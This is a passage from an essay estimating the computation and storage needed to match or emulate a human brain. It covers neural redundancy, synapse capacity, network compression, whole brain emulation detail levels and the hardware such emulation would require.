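Information reaches 95% of its limit, I, when the number of neurons, N, is 19 × I/a, where a is the information each neuron would add if there were no limit. In these mice, this was tens of thousands of neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in the primary visual cortex. On this estimate, a mouse could lose about nine-tenths of that area, if the loss were spread evenly, and keep nearly all its information about direction.

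That conclusion depends on extending a curve from about 330 neurons to a population hundreds of times larger. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed larger recordings, of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The mice saw gratings tilted at 43 to 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree. Shared noise slowed the growth of information, but there was no sign of levelling off. In one mouse, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons (N^0.517). Growth must eventually stop because the retina supplies limited information, but the limit may lie beyond the number of neurons in the area.

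Moosavi and colleagues also corrected for the bias caused by a limited number of trials. Putting the corrected averages for the five mice into their formula gives an exponent of about 0.71. The table compares what a cut to a tenth would do under each assumption.

| Assumption | Information left | Error grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 10% | 3.2 |
| Moosavi and colleagues, corrected average | 19% | 2.3 |
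| Moosavi and colleagues, one mouse | 30% | 1.8 |
| Correlation of 0.1, from 100 neurons to 10 | 57% | 1.3 |
| Kafashan and colleagues, if the area has ten times the neurons needed for 95% | about 95% | 1.02 |

The larger recordings deserve more weight, since they needed much less extrapolation. They suggest that losing nine-tenths of the neurons would roughly double the error, which would be harmful but not disastrous.

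In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. From that activity they could distinguish tilts only 0.35 degrees apart, almost 100 times finer than mice achieve in behavioural tests. Either something later in the brain limits what a mouse can report, or the mouse doesn't use all the precision it has. With a tenth of the neurons and independent noise, the threshold would be 3.2 times larger but still about 30 times finer than in the behavioural tests, so a mouse might not notice the loss.

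Neurons in the visual cortex that are redundant for one judgement also carry information about other things, so this redundancy doesn't make nine-tenths of the cortex useless. Kafashan and colleagues looked for a small group of neurons that would be enough by itself. The best 30% of neurons for telling apart one pair of directions held about 90% of the information about that pair, but only about 55% of the information about another pair. When the team chose neurons to do well on average across all the directions, they needed no fewer than if they had chosen at random. An animal also has to see shape, colour and position, so the redundancy measured for one judgement overstates how much of the tissue is redundant.

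Recordings from the auditory system also support this. *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* found that the benefit of adding neurons to a group in the auditory thalamus or cortex levelled off while the group was still very small. The electrodes there ran through cells tuned to the same pitch, which receive many of the same inputs. The pattern differed in a midbrain area where the electrodes crossed cells tuned to many pitches. Neurons are most redundant when they do the same job, so a brain with many jobs needs more than one small group.

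Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used lasers to switch on chosen neurons in the whisker area of the mouse cortex. The mice had learned to lick for sugar water when they sensed the stimulation. They could detect about 14 active neurons, and performance stopped improving at about 37. The brain can therefore pick up a tiny signal, but the experiment doesn't show that so few neurons are enough for perception, because the mice still had the rest of their brains to notice the signal, remember what it meant and move the tongue. Neighbouring neurons also became quieter in response, so even the signal involved more cells than the lasers switched on.

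Digital chips have so little noise that a machine wouldn't need to average it out. If ten neurons only reduce the noise in one signal, a single number could replace them. Such groups are hard to find, because neurons with similar responses still differ in ways that matter for other tasks.

### Circuits that can't share what they learn

A convolutional network, a common kind of artificial vision system, learns one edge detector and applies it everywhere in a picture. Byrnes describes the primary visual cortex as hundreds of thousands of small units, called cortical columns, each handling a tiny part of the visual field. The brain can't copy synapse strengths from one place to another, so each column probably has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas a computer could store the result once.

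Sharing would save a great deal of storage in the visual cortex but much less in the cortex as a whole. Based on Byrnes's estimate of the visual cortex's size, eliminating all of its storage would reduce the total by only 18%, a redundancy factor of about 1.2. Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for most other areas. The visual cortex's columns may not be exact copies either, because the retina samples the centre of the visual field much more densely than the edges.

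Sharing doesn't reduce the amount of computing, because a convolutional network still has to apply its edge detector at every position in every picture. An engineer who works on AI chips argued in a comment on Byrnes's post that sharing may not even save much working memory, because processors that run in parallel each need their own copy of the detector nearby.

### How much a synapse stores

Byrnes estimated the brain's stored information by comparing it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* builds the estimate in four steps:

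1. GPT-3 could probably fit into 100 gigabytes (GB) with little loss of performance.
2. It contains perhaps 100 times as much about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any person knows, so a person's share of this knowledge would take about 1 GB.
3. At least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores about 10 GB, or roughly 10^11 bits.
4. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which gives 0.001 bits per synapse.

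As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, and Byrnes thought that rate was, if anything, too high.

The estimate depends on several guesses. The factor of 100 is the hardest to defend, because nobody has measured in bits how much a person knows. One commenter objected that the argument assumes its conclusion, since it treats a language model from 2022 as storing everything that human-level language needs. Byrnes replied that people's advantage comes more from working out unfamiliar problems than from stored knowledge, and asked what the missing terabytes of information would be about. The language models of 2026 do much better than GPT-3, but this doesn't settle the argument, because better training and larger size have both contributed.

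In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB, or about 0.01 bits per synapse, after a reader brought up people with extraordinary memories. The best-known example is Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, they would take up 9 GB, nearly all of the original limit. Byrnes thought that efficient compression might reduce the text to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. Most people reason well without a memory like Peek's, so his case is better evidence of how much a brain can hold than of how much intelligence requires.

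Both figures are close to the low end of Turing's range for the brain's storage, 10^10 to 10^15 bits. If the brain stores 10 GB, the 10^9 bits Turing allowed for the imitation game are about an eightieth of that.

A synapse could hold much more than a hundredth of a bit. Larger synapses are generally stronger, so biologists estimate their capacity from how many sizes the brain can reliably tell apart. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) reports cases in the rat hippocampus where one axon, a neuron's output fibre, formed two or more synapses on the same branch of another neuron. These synapses had received the same signals, so perfectly precise learning would have made them the same size. Any difference between them shows how imprecise learning is, and therefore how many sizes the brain can reliably tell apart.

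A synapse with n distinguishable states can hold at most log2(n) bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine in several species, or about 4 to 10 states, and cites earlier estimates of about 2.7 to 4.7 bits. At 1.9 to 3.4 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 24,000 to 43,000 GB, which is 240 to 430 times Byrnes's corrected limit and 2,400 to 4,300 times the original one.

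The gap doesn't mean that the brain could lose 99% of its synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that limits of this kind assume an ideal observer who can inspect each synapse directly. A brain can use only what its neurons can retrieve through their own signals, which is less. Synapses also take part in computing. Byrnes suggests that if 1,000 different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to bring it to all of them. Several neighbouring synapses may also have to act together as one connection.

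### Whether compact storage costs more computation

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the computing needed for human-level AI, accepts that the brain may store far less than its synapses could hold, but objects that efficient circuits are rarely compact. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he compares two ways to store a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can represent the whole scene, but it must use all its parameters to work out what is at any one point. A large lookup table takes much more space but finds the answer in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the table in having many synapses but using few of them at a time.

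If that is right, compressing the brain's knowledge would increase the number of operations, so it would be a mistake to divide both storage and speed by the same redundancy factor. If the knowledge is left uncompressed, Cannell estimates that a model with 10^14 synapses would need to read about 10^14 bytes a second from memory. The gaming graphics card that Byrnes had in mind reads 10^12, so the model would need about 100 cards.

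Byrnes answered that if the brain's bulky storage saved computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He assumed that the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, so the language-related tenth of the cortex would perform about 3 × 10^12 in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. Running GPT-3 forwards and then backwards, as in training, takes about 3 × 10^11, a tenth as many. Cannell recalculated both figures and got about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the cortex, which makes them roughly equal. He added that the cortex learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3, or less.

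The comparison is too rough to show which is more efficient, since nobody knows how much GPT-3 computation corresponds to one human thought. But Cannell's general point still holds. Trading space for time is common in computing, so a hundredfold reduction in storage doesn't bring a hundredfold increase in speed unless an algorithm achieves both.

### Large to learn, small to run

Engineers regularly make trained networks smaller. *A survey of model compression techniques* (2025) divides the methods into four groups. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it with fewer bits. Low-rank decomposition replaces a large table of numbers with smaller tables whose product is nearly the same. In distillation, engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Quantization has no obvious use for a brain, because a synapse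 with 4 to 10 states is already very coarse. Pruning and distillation are more relevant to how many neurons and synapses a mind needs.

Engineers usually get a better small network by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. This is partly because they can use the trained large network to generate answers for millions of new examples, which give the small network far more to learn from. With more examples, the small network is less likely to overfit, which means matching its training examples without learning the rule behind them.

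The large network may also need room for hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. In the 2024 corrections, Byrnes suggests that a learning system keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. After training, engineers can discard nearly all of these and keep the model of the world that worked. The lottery ticket hypothesis is a related proposal that a large network succeeds because it contains many possible small networks, at least one of which happens to start with values that train well.

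Byrnes guesses that if a network can shrink by 99.9%, there is probably some way to learn directly in the compressed form. But a commenter gave a case where saving space again makes training slower. Mathematicians can describe certain infinitely large networks without storing infinitely many parameters, but training then takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes a hundred times as long.

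### A compact model of monkey neurons

In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) studied how large a network has to be to predict how a single neuron in a monkey's V4 will respond to a picture. V4 is an area in the middle of the visual system whose neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours.

The researchers recorded from three monkeys over 44 sessions, measuring about 50 neurons per session as the monkeys viewed roughly 78,000 different images in all. They fed the intermediate results of ResNet50, an existing object-recognition network, into a group of new networks trained to predict the neurons' responses. Each new network overfitted in its own way, so averaging their predictions cancelled many of the errors. The complete model had 60 million parameters.

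To compress the large model, they used it to predict the neurons' responses to 12 million images and trained a much smaller network on those predictions. They then removed the filters, or small pattern detectors, that contributed least, retraining the network as they went. They stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5% relative to the large model. The compact models had roughly 12,000 parameters each, about one five-thousandth as many as the large model, and typically 164 filters instead of about 150,000.

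The table gives each model's accuracy as the median share of a neuron's predictable variation that the model explained, after correction for noise.

| Model | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Large model, 60 million parameters | 0.60 |
| Compact model, about 12,000 parameters | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 without the added networks | 0.45 |
| Small network trained directly on the monkey data | 0.11 |

The small network in the last row couldn't learn the answer when it was trained on the recordings alone. It was big enough to represent the answer, since the same kind of network worked after distillation.

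The team also used each compact model to design an image that should excite its neuron as much as possible. The monkeys' real neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly to these images as to randomly chosen ones, so the models had captured much of what the neurons respond to. The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026), also reports strong compression for areas earlier and later in the visual system.

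The factor of 5,000 still doesn't measure redundancy in V4, because each compact model predicts a single neuron, while the large one covers all of the roughly 2,200 neurons recorded. Separate compact models for all of them would have about 26 million parameters in total, almost half as many as the large model. A combined version could be smaller, because the compact models use similar filters in their early stages, but the saving for a whole area would be far less than 5,000-fold. The experiment showed that earlier models were much bigger than they needed to be, but it didn't involve removing any brain tissue from a monkey.

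Compression works less well on some other models of the brain. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025) compressed networks that predict human brain scans. Removing filters made these models only 1.2 to 2 times smaller at similar accuracy. The studies used different methods and accuracy limits. Each point in a brain scan also combines the activity of many neurons, so predicting it may take more filters than predicting one neuron.

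Predicting neurons' activity is also much easier than seeing. Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the V4 study, says in NPR's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) that AI systems need to do more than shrink to perform as well as a human brain. He gives the example of recognising a friend who has a suntan or a new haircut.

A compact V4 model also no longer learns, and a worker who couldn't learn would be limited much as Henry Molaison was by his memory loss. A system that matched a human worker would need some spare capacity for new skills, even if a copy that couldn't learn could answer today's questions without it. Byrnes considers continuous learning essential, but guesses that keeping track of unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the signals passing through synapses. If so, the spare capacity uses a lot of memory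 but very little computation, and removing it would hardly reduce the FLOP/s the brain needs.

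## What it takes to emulate a whole brain

The first term in the product is the amount of computing that would reproduce a whole brain. Whole brain emulation is the most literal way to reproduce one. The compact models of monkey neurons only had to give the right responses, but an emulation has to produce them the way the brain does, part by part. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

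### From tissue to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. The model also needs a body, real or simulated.

Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The largest piece of human brain scanned this way is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly a millionth of the whole. The scan produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but the first release included only 104 cells that people had fully checked, and each check took more than 3.5 hours. At current speeds, scanning a whole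 human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

Scanning time depends on volume, so leaving out tissue before the scan saves less time than you would expect from neuron counts. Based on regional masses, omitting the cerebellum would save about a tenth of the scanning time, and also omitting one cerebral hemisphere would bring the saving to about half.

The next step is to work out how each part behaves. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but electron microscope images reveal few of the molecules that determine how strongly and quickly neurons respond. In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers stimulated neurons and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Structure still helps, since the size of a synapse in the mouse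 cortex reliably predicts its strength.

Recordings can fill some of the gaps for small animals but not for people, in whom a single probe picks up about 100 neurons at best. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore proposes learning the rules that link structure to function in worms, fish and flies, then applying them to larger brains. This will work only if the rules carry over between species.

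Running the model means calculating, moment by moment, how every neuron and synapse changes. Among common models of a spiking neuron, leaky integrate-and-fire needs the least computation. It adds up the neuron's input while some of the charge leaks away, and fires a spike when the total reaches a threshold, which takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Researchers can also split a neuron into compartments so that its branches can have different voltages at the same time.

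Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could run without a body only for short periods, since people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. Simulating a body takes fairly little computing power. In 2008 an ordinary workstation could already simulate a human skeleton of 200 bones with simple muscles. Realistic muscle tissue would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and simulated surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several times as much.

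### Eleven levels of detail

The computing power needed for the brain model itself depends mainly on how much biology it includes. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels of detail from John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | What it assumes can be left out | Storage (terabytes) | Computing (FLOP/s) |
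|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information and how the brain processes it | The brain's physical organisation | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Brain regions | Each region as a single unit, with its connections | Differences between neurons within a region | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | Individual spikes | 50 | 10^15 |
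| 4. Spiking neurons | Spikes and the changing state of synapses | Ion channels and currents | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Those concentrations | Protein levels and gene activity | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Protein levels and gene activity | How proteins join into complexes | 10^7 | 10^26 |
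| 8. Protein complexes | The states of the complexes | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations and the cell's internal geometry | The motion of individual molecules | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and velocity of each molecule | Quantum effects | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |

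The range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites runs from level 3 to level 9.

An emulation can safely leave out small-scale details only if the larger-scale behaviour doesn't depend on them, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a computer, small changes in current don't alter the results, so a program that imitates an old games console can reproduce the console's logic and ignore the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict them accurately without simulating the small eddies. If the brain turned out to have no scale below which details could be ignored, emulating it would be infeasible.

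In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected the cut-off to be between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. These were guesses by a small group, and even the majority's range covers a factor of ten million in computing power, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

Needing only a tenth of the brain would matter less than which level an emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated from the trends of the time that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, emulating a tenth of the brain would become affordable about four to six years sooner than emulating all of it, at any level. Needing level 5 instead of level 4 would delay an emulation by 15 to 26 years.

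### Two scenarios from 2025

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates the computing resources needed for two example models, which correspond roughly to levels 4 and 5, but doesn't try to determine which level is enough. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and each spike that reaches a synapse produces a response that rises and then fades. In the more detailed model, every neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and synapses become temporarily weaker or stronger with repeated use.

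In both scenarios, a worm or a fly brain would fit on a single modern graphics chip, and a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but xAI's Colossus was large enough when it had 100,000 H100 chips and could in theory perform more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

Emulating a whole brain could take more computation than either scenario estimates. Both leave out glial cells and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. A more accurate model of a neuron might also need hundreds of compartments instead of five. Both scenarios also omit the lasting changes in synapses that store what a person learns, so the emulated person, much like Henry Molaison, couldn't form new memories. The estimates therefore cover running a brain's circuits for a while, but not the learning that a working life requires.

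### How often to update a synapse

The computation needed to emulate a brain can depend more on the simulation method than on the brain's size. Simulations usually update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. With 10^14 synapses, that is 10^18 synapse updates a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike a second, the total is 10^14 updates a second.

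| Method | Whole brain (updates a second) | A tenth of the synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^18 | 10^17 |
| Only when a spike arrives | 10^14 | 10^13 |

Simulating a whole brain with event-driven updates takes a thousandth as many updates as simulating a tenth of a brain with updates at fixed time steps. This assumes that neurons average one spike a second, which is reasonable because neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4. Lennie's energy limit of 0.16 spikes a second would lower the event-driven total to 1.6 × 10^13 updates a second. Each update takes several operations, so the figures in FLOP/s would be somewhat higher.

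The saving is smaller in practice. When many neurons fire at once, keeping track of the events takes up some of the time saved. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons also change continuously, so the computer has to keep updating them even when no spikes arrive. At 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, a five-compartment neuron needs 5 million FLOP/s, and 86 billion of them need about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The neurons then need far more computation than the synapses.

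In that case the amount of computing depends on the number of neurons, so leaving out the cerebellum makes a much bigger difference. It would remove about 80% of the computing with detailed neurons and event-driven synapses, whereas with fixed updates, synapses account for most of the computing and the cerebellum has only 1% to 8% of them. Leaving out one hemisphere as well would reduce the computing to about 9%, so here Shiller's reasons do lead to roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s. But this assumes five compartments for every granule cell in the cerebellum. A simpler model might be enough for such tiny cells, and leaving out the cerebellum would then make less difference.

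### Memory and communication

For brains the size of a mouse's or larger, the hardware problem is mainly storing the model and moving data, because processors have improved much faster than memory. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Memory capacity has fallen behind too. The El Capitan supercomputer does about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

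The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip could do that much arithmetic, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to seven chips. The compute estimate seems to be for event-driven synapses, which are updated only when a spike arrives, because updating thousands of synapses per neuron 10,000 times a second would take far more computation.

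A smaller brain would help most with memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 100,000 of them hold 8,000 terabytes, exactly what Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 requires. Level 5 wouldn't fit, but a tenth of a level 5 brain would take up only an eighth of the cluster's memory. It would still run slowly, because a tenth of 10^22 FLOP/s is ten times what the cluster can do.

Communication is harder to estimate because it depends on which neurons connect to which. If two connected neurons are on different chips, every spike between them has to travel from one chip to the other, and the chips may sit idle until it arrives. One analysis found that memory speed and delays between chips limited every type of neuron simulation it examined, especially when neurons had many inputs. Emulating only a tenth of the brain would reduce this traffic, but nobody can say by how much without a wiring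 diagram of the human brain.

Some chips are designed for event-driven work and keep memory close to the processors. The largest system described in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780.

### Simulations as large as a human brain

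Researchers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but none is an emulation, because nobody has the wiring diagram. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, and one second of activity took 50 days. The connections would have taken too much memory to store, so the program regenerated them each time it used them. An emulation couldn't do this, since it has to store the connections of one particular brain.

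In 2021, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. They placed connections at random, following statistics from anatomical studies. To test the model, they compared its resting activity with recordings and had it reproduce a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Its output neurons fired at rates within the range seen in animals.

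The largest simulation of the whole human brain in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how fast the neurons fired. Brain scans supplied the density of neurons in each region and the chance that two regions were connected. The simulated activity had a correlation of 0.75 with real scans across the cortex, and it predicted people's emotional ratings of pictures with a correlation of 0.655.

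These results are weaker than they may seem. The team had adjusted the model to match scans of the same task, so some agreement was expected. The model's cortical neurons also averaged only 1,000 input synapses each, compared with 17,500 by Lennie's figures. The model does show that computers can handle the number of neurons, but not which of them a mind needs.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice

Models of small animals are better evidence about how much detail is enough, because researchers can compare them with the real animal. As of September 2025, the most convincing model of a whole brain was of the fruit fly's. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from the wiring diagram of an adult female. It has more than 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and owns shares in the brain emulation company Eon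 Systems.

The team adjusted only one number, which sets the strength of every synapse in the brain. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

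This is good evidence that level 4 is enough for some behaviour. The model has no ion channels, neuromodulation or electrical junctions between cells, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. But feeding and grooming are short, well-studied responses with fairly direct routes from sensor to muscle. The model has no body and doesn't learn, so we can't infer much from its success about how much detail memory or planning would need.

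The worm has only 300 neurons and the oldest wiring diagram, but it has been harder to model. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and its nervous system relies heavily on chemicals that act outside synapses. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in the same zigzag pattern as a real worm. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and the whole network against scans of brain activity. When they removed the connections between neurons, the simulated worm had trouble moving forward.

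Another group tried to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without using its wiring. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Reaching the group's goal of 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A wiring diagram can therefore replace a great deal of data, even though it doesn't fully describe the brain.

A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can record most of its brain at once. A benchmark called ZAPBench gives a model 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. The models predict most accurately a short way ahead. No complete wiring diagram of a zebrafish was available in September 2025, so the models based on wiring cover only parts of the brain. One such model, with about 3,000 neurons, correctly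 predicted how different groups of neurons respond to the position of the eyes. A separate model of the fish's visual circuits controlled a swimming robot, which used sight to hold its position in moving water.

For mice, there are only models of parts of the brain. The Allen Institute simulated a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, together about 0.3% of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The simulated neurons responded to moving stripes at rates similar to those recorded in real mice. But a later study found that the electrical currents in each layer didn't match those in real mice, and correcting them required changing the strengths of connections and adding feedback from other areas. The original model had produced roughly the right output for partly the wrong reasons, which an emulation is supposed to avoid.

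### What an emulation could leave out

Besides neurons and synapses, a living brain contains or depends on many things that an emulation might not need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to include them.

| Candidate | Cost of including it | What could suffer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | About 0.02% more neurons | Learned control of the body |
| Body chemistry | 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most changing over seconds or longer | Hunger, thirst and other bodily drives |
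| Neuromodulators | More than 200 known substances | Mood, learning and perception |
| Glial cells | At least ten times the storage, with a much smaller increase in computing | Unclear, though they can excite or inhibit nearby neurons |
| Growth of new neurons | Small | Long-term memory and adaptation |
| Electric fields between neurons | About 10 terabytes, and as much processing as a detailed model of every cell | Probably little outside a few areas such as smell |

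Most of these add too little to the total to be worth removing. Leaving out the spinal cord would save almost nothing, and the emulated person might need months to learn to move again. The main exception is glial cells. The usual estimates already exclude them, so leaving them out wouldn't reduce the total. But if they turned out to be essential, the extra storage would cancel the whole saving from a tenfold smaller brain.

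Sandberg and Bostrom consider the computation needed to simulate the body a tiny fraction of the total, which is true if the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s or more. If event-driven methods reduced the brain's requirement to around 10^15 FLOP/s, a realistic body and surroundings would need nearly as much computation as the brain, and simplifying them would save more than removing most brain regions. A simple body would probably be enough for intellectual work.

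The large savings have to come from removing brain regions, but an emulation copies a brain that grew up with all of them. Deleting a region from an emulated adult would be more like a sudden stroke than like growing up without it, as EG did. Neurons that used to receive signals from the missing region would lose that input, and the rest of the brain would need time and lasting changes in its synapses to adjust. Neither of the 2025 scenarios includes such changes, so an emulation based on either one couldn't recover.

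An engineer could replace the missing region with a simple substitute that supplies the signals other regions normally receive from it. For the visual cortex of someone who only exchanges text, steady background activity might be enough. The cerebellum would be harder to replace because its output depends on what the cortex is doing. The engineer would have to train the substitute to reproduce that relationship, using recordings of the full emulation. This is again a form of compression, and it requires knowing at least the region's inputs and outputs.

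### Finding out what can go

A big advantage of emulation over surgery is that the damage is reversible. Researchers could copy the emulation, delete part of the copy and see what it could still do. Shiu and colleagues already do something similar when they silence neurons in the model fly. In principle, this would show which parts are dispensable without explaining what any of them does, which fits the idea that emulation needs little understanding.

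The method can mislead when parts can cover for each other. Many people manage without a left hemisphere and others without a right one, so testing each separately could wrongly suggest that both can be removed. Testing every combination is impossible, since 100 removable parts give 2^100, or about 10^30, possible brains. Researchers would have to remove parts gradually from a copy that might be a person, letting it adapt and testing it again after each step. They might end up with a smaller brain that is still much larger than the smallest possible.

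The result would depend on the tests. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a large battery of tests for deciding which details are worth including. They work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which is devoted to moving minds to other substrates, and they assume that emulation will succeed. They designed their approach to measure how closely an emulation resembles the original person, but it would also be useful for deciding what to trim.

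Some of the tests measure the network's activity, such as how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary and how the network responds to a stimulus. They can expose errors that come from the simulation itself, such as neurons firing together when they shouldn't because the time steps are too long. The other tests measure behaviour and include mazes, mental rotation, vocabulary, retelling stories, remembering personal events and playing an instrument. In one memory test, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier.

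Linssen and Koene want the emulation to get the same scores as the original person, not the highest possible ones, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. A trimmed emulation built for intellectual work would need a different standard: whether it reasons, converses and learns as well as the original person. It could fail the tests of movement and vision, and its network activity would differ from the original's because part of the network would be gone. The learning tests would have to run for days or weeks to reveal a memory loss like Molaison's.

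Small losses may also be hard to notice one at a time. Linssen and Koene point out that hundreds of genetic variants each affect intelligence test scores by a tiny amount, and that small effects can interact. The same could be true of small cuts to a brain. Removing compartments from a model neuron also increases its error gradually, and there is no established rule for how many to keep, so someone has to choose an acceptable loss. Researchers haven't agreed on which tests to use or what scores would count as a pass. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient.

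Trimming by trial and error also can't reduce the resources needed for the first emulation, because researchers would need a working copy of the whole brain before they could start removing parts. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expect that the first emulations may have to include more biological detail than later ones, since nobody will yet have had a chance to find out which details are unnecessary.

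## How much computation would match the brain's performance

A system that only has to match the brain's performance can leave out any biological detail that doesn't affect the results. For example, locusts jump away from approaching objects, and one neuron involved seems to compute logarithms and multiply through its electrical behaviour. An emulation that included ion channels would have to track the currents inside that neuron, but a program could do the arithmetic directly.

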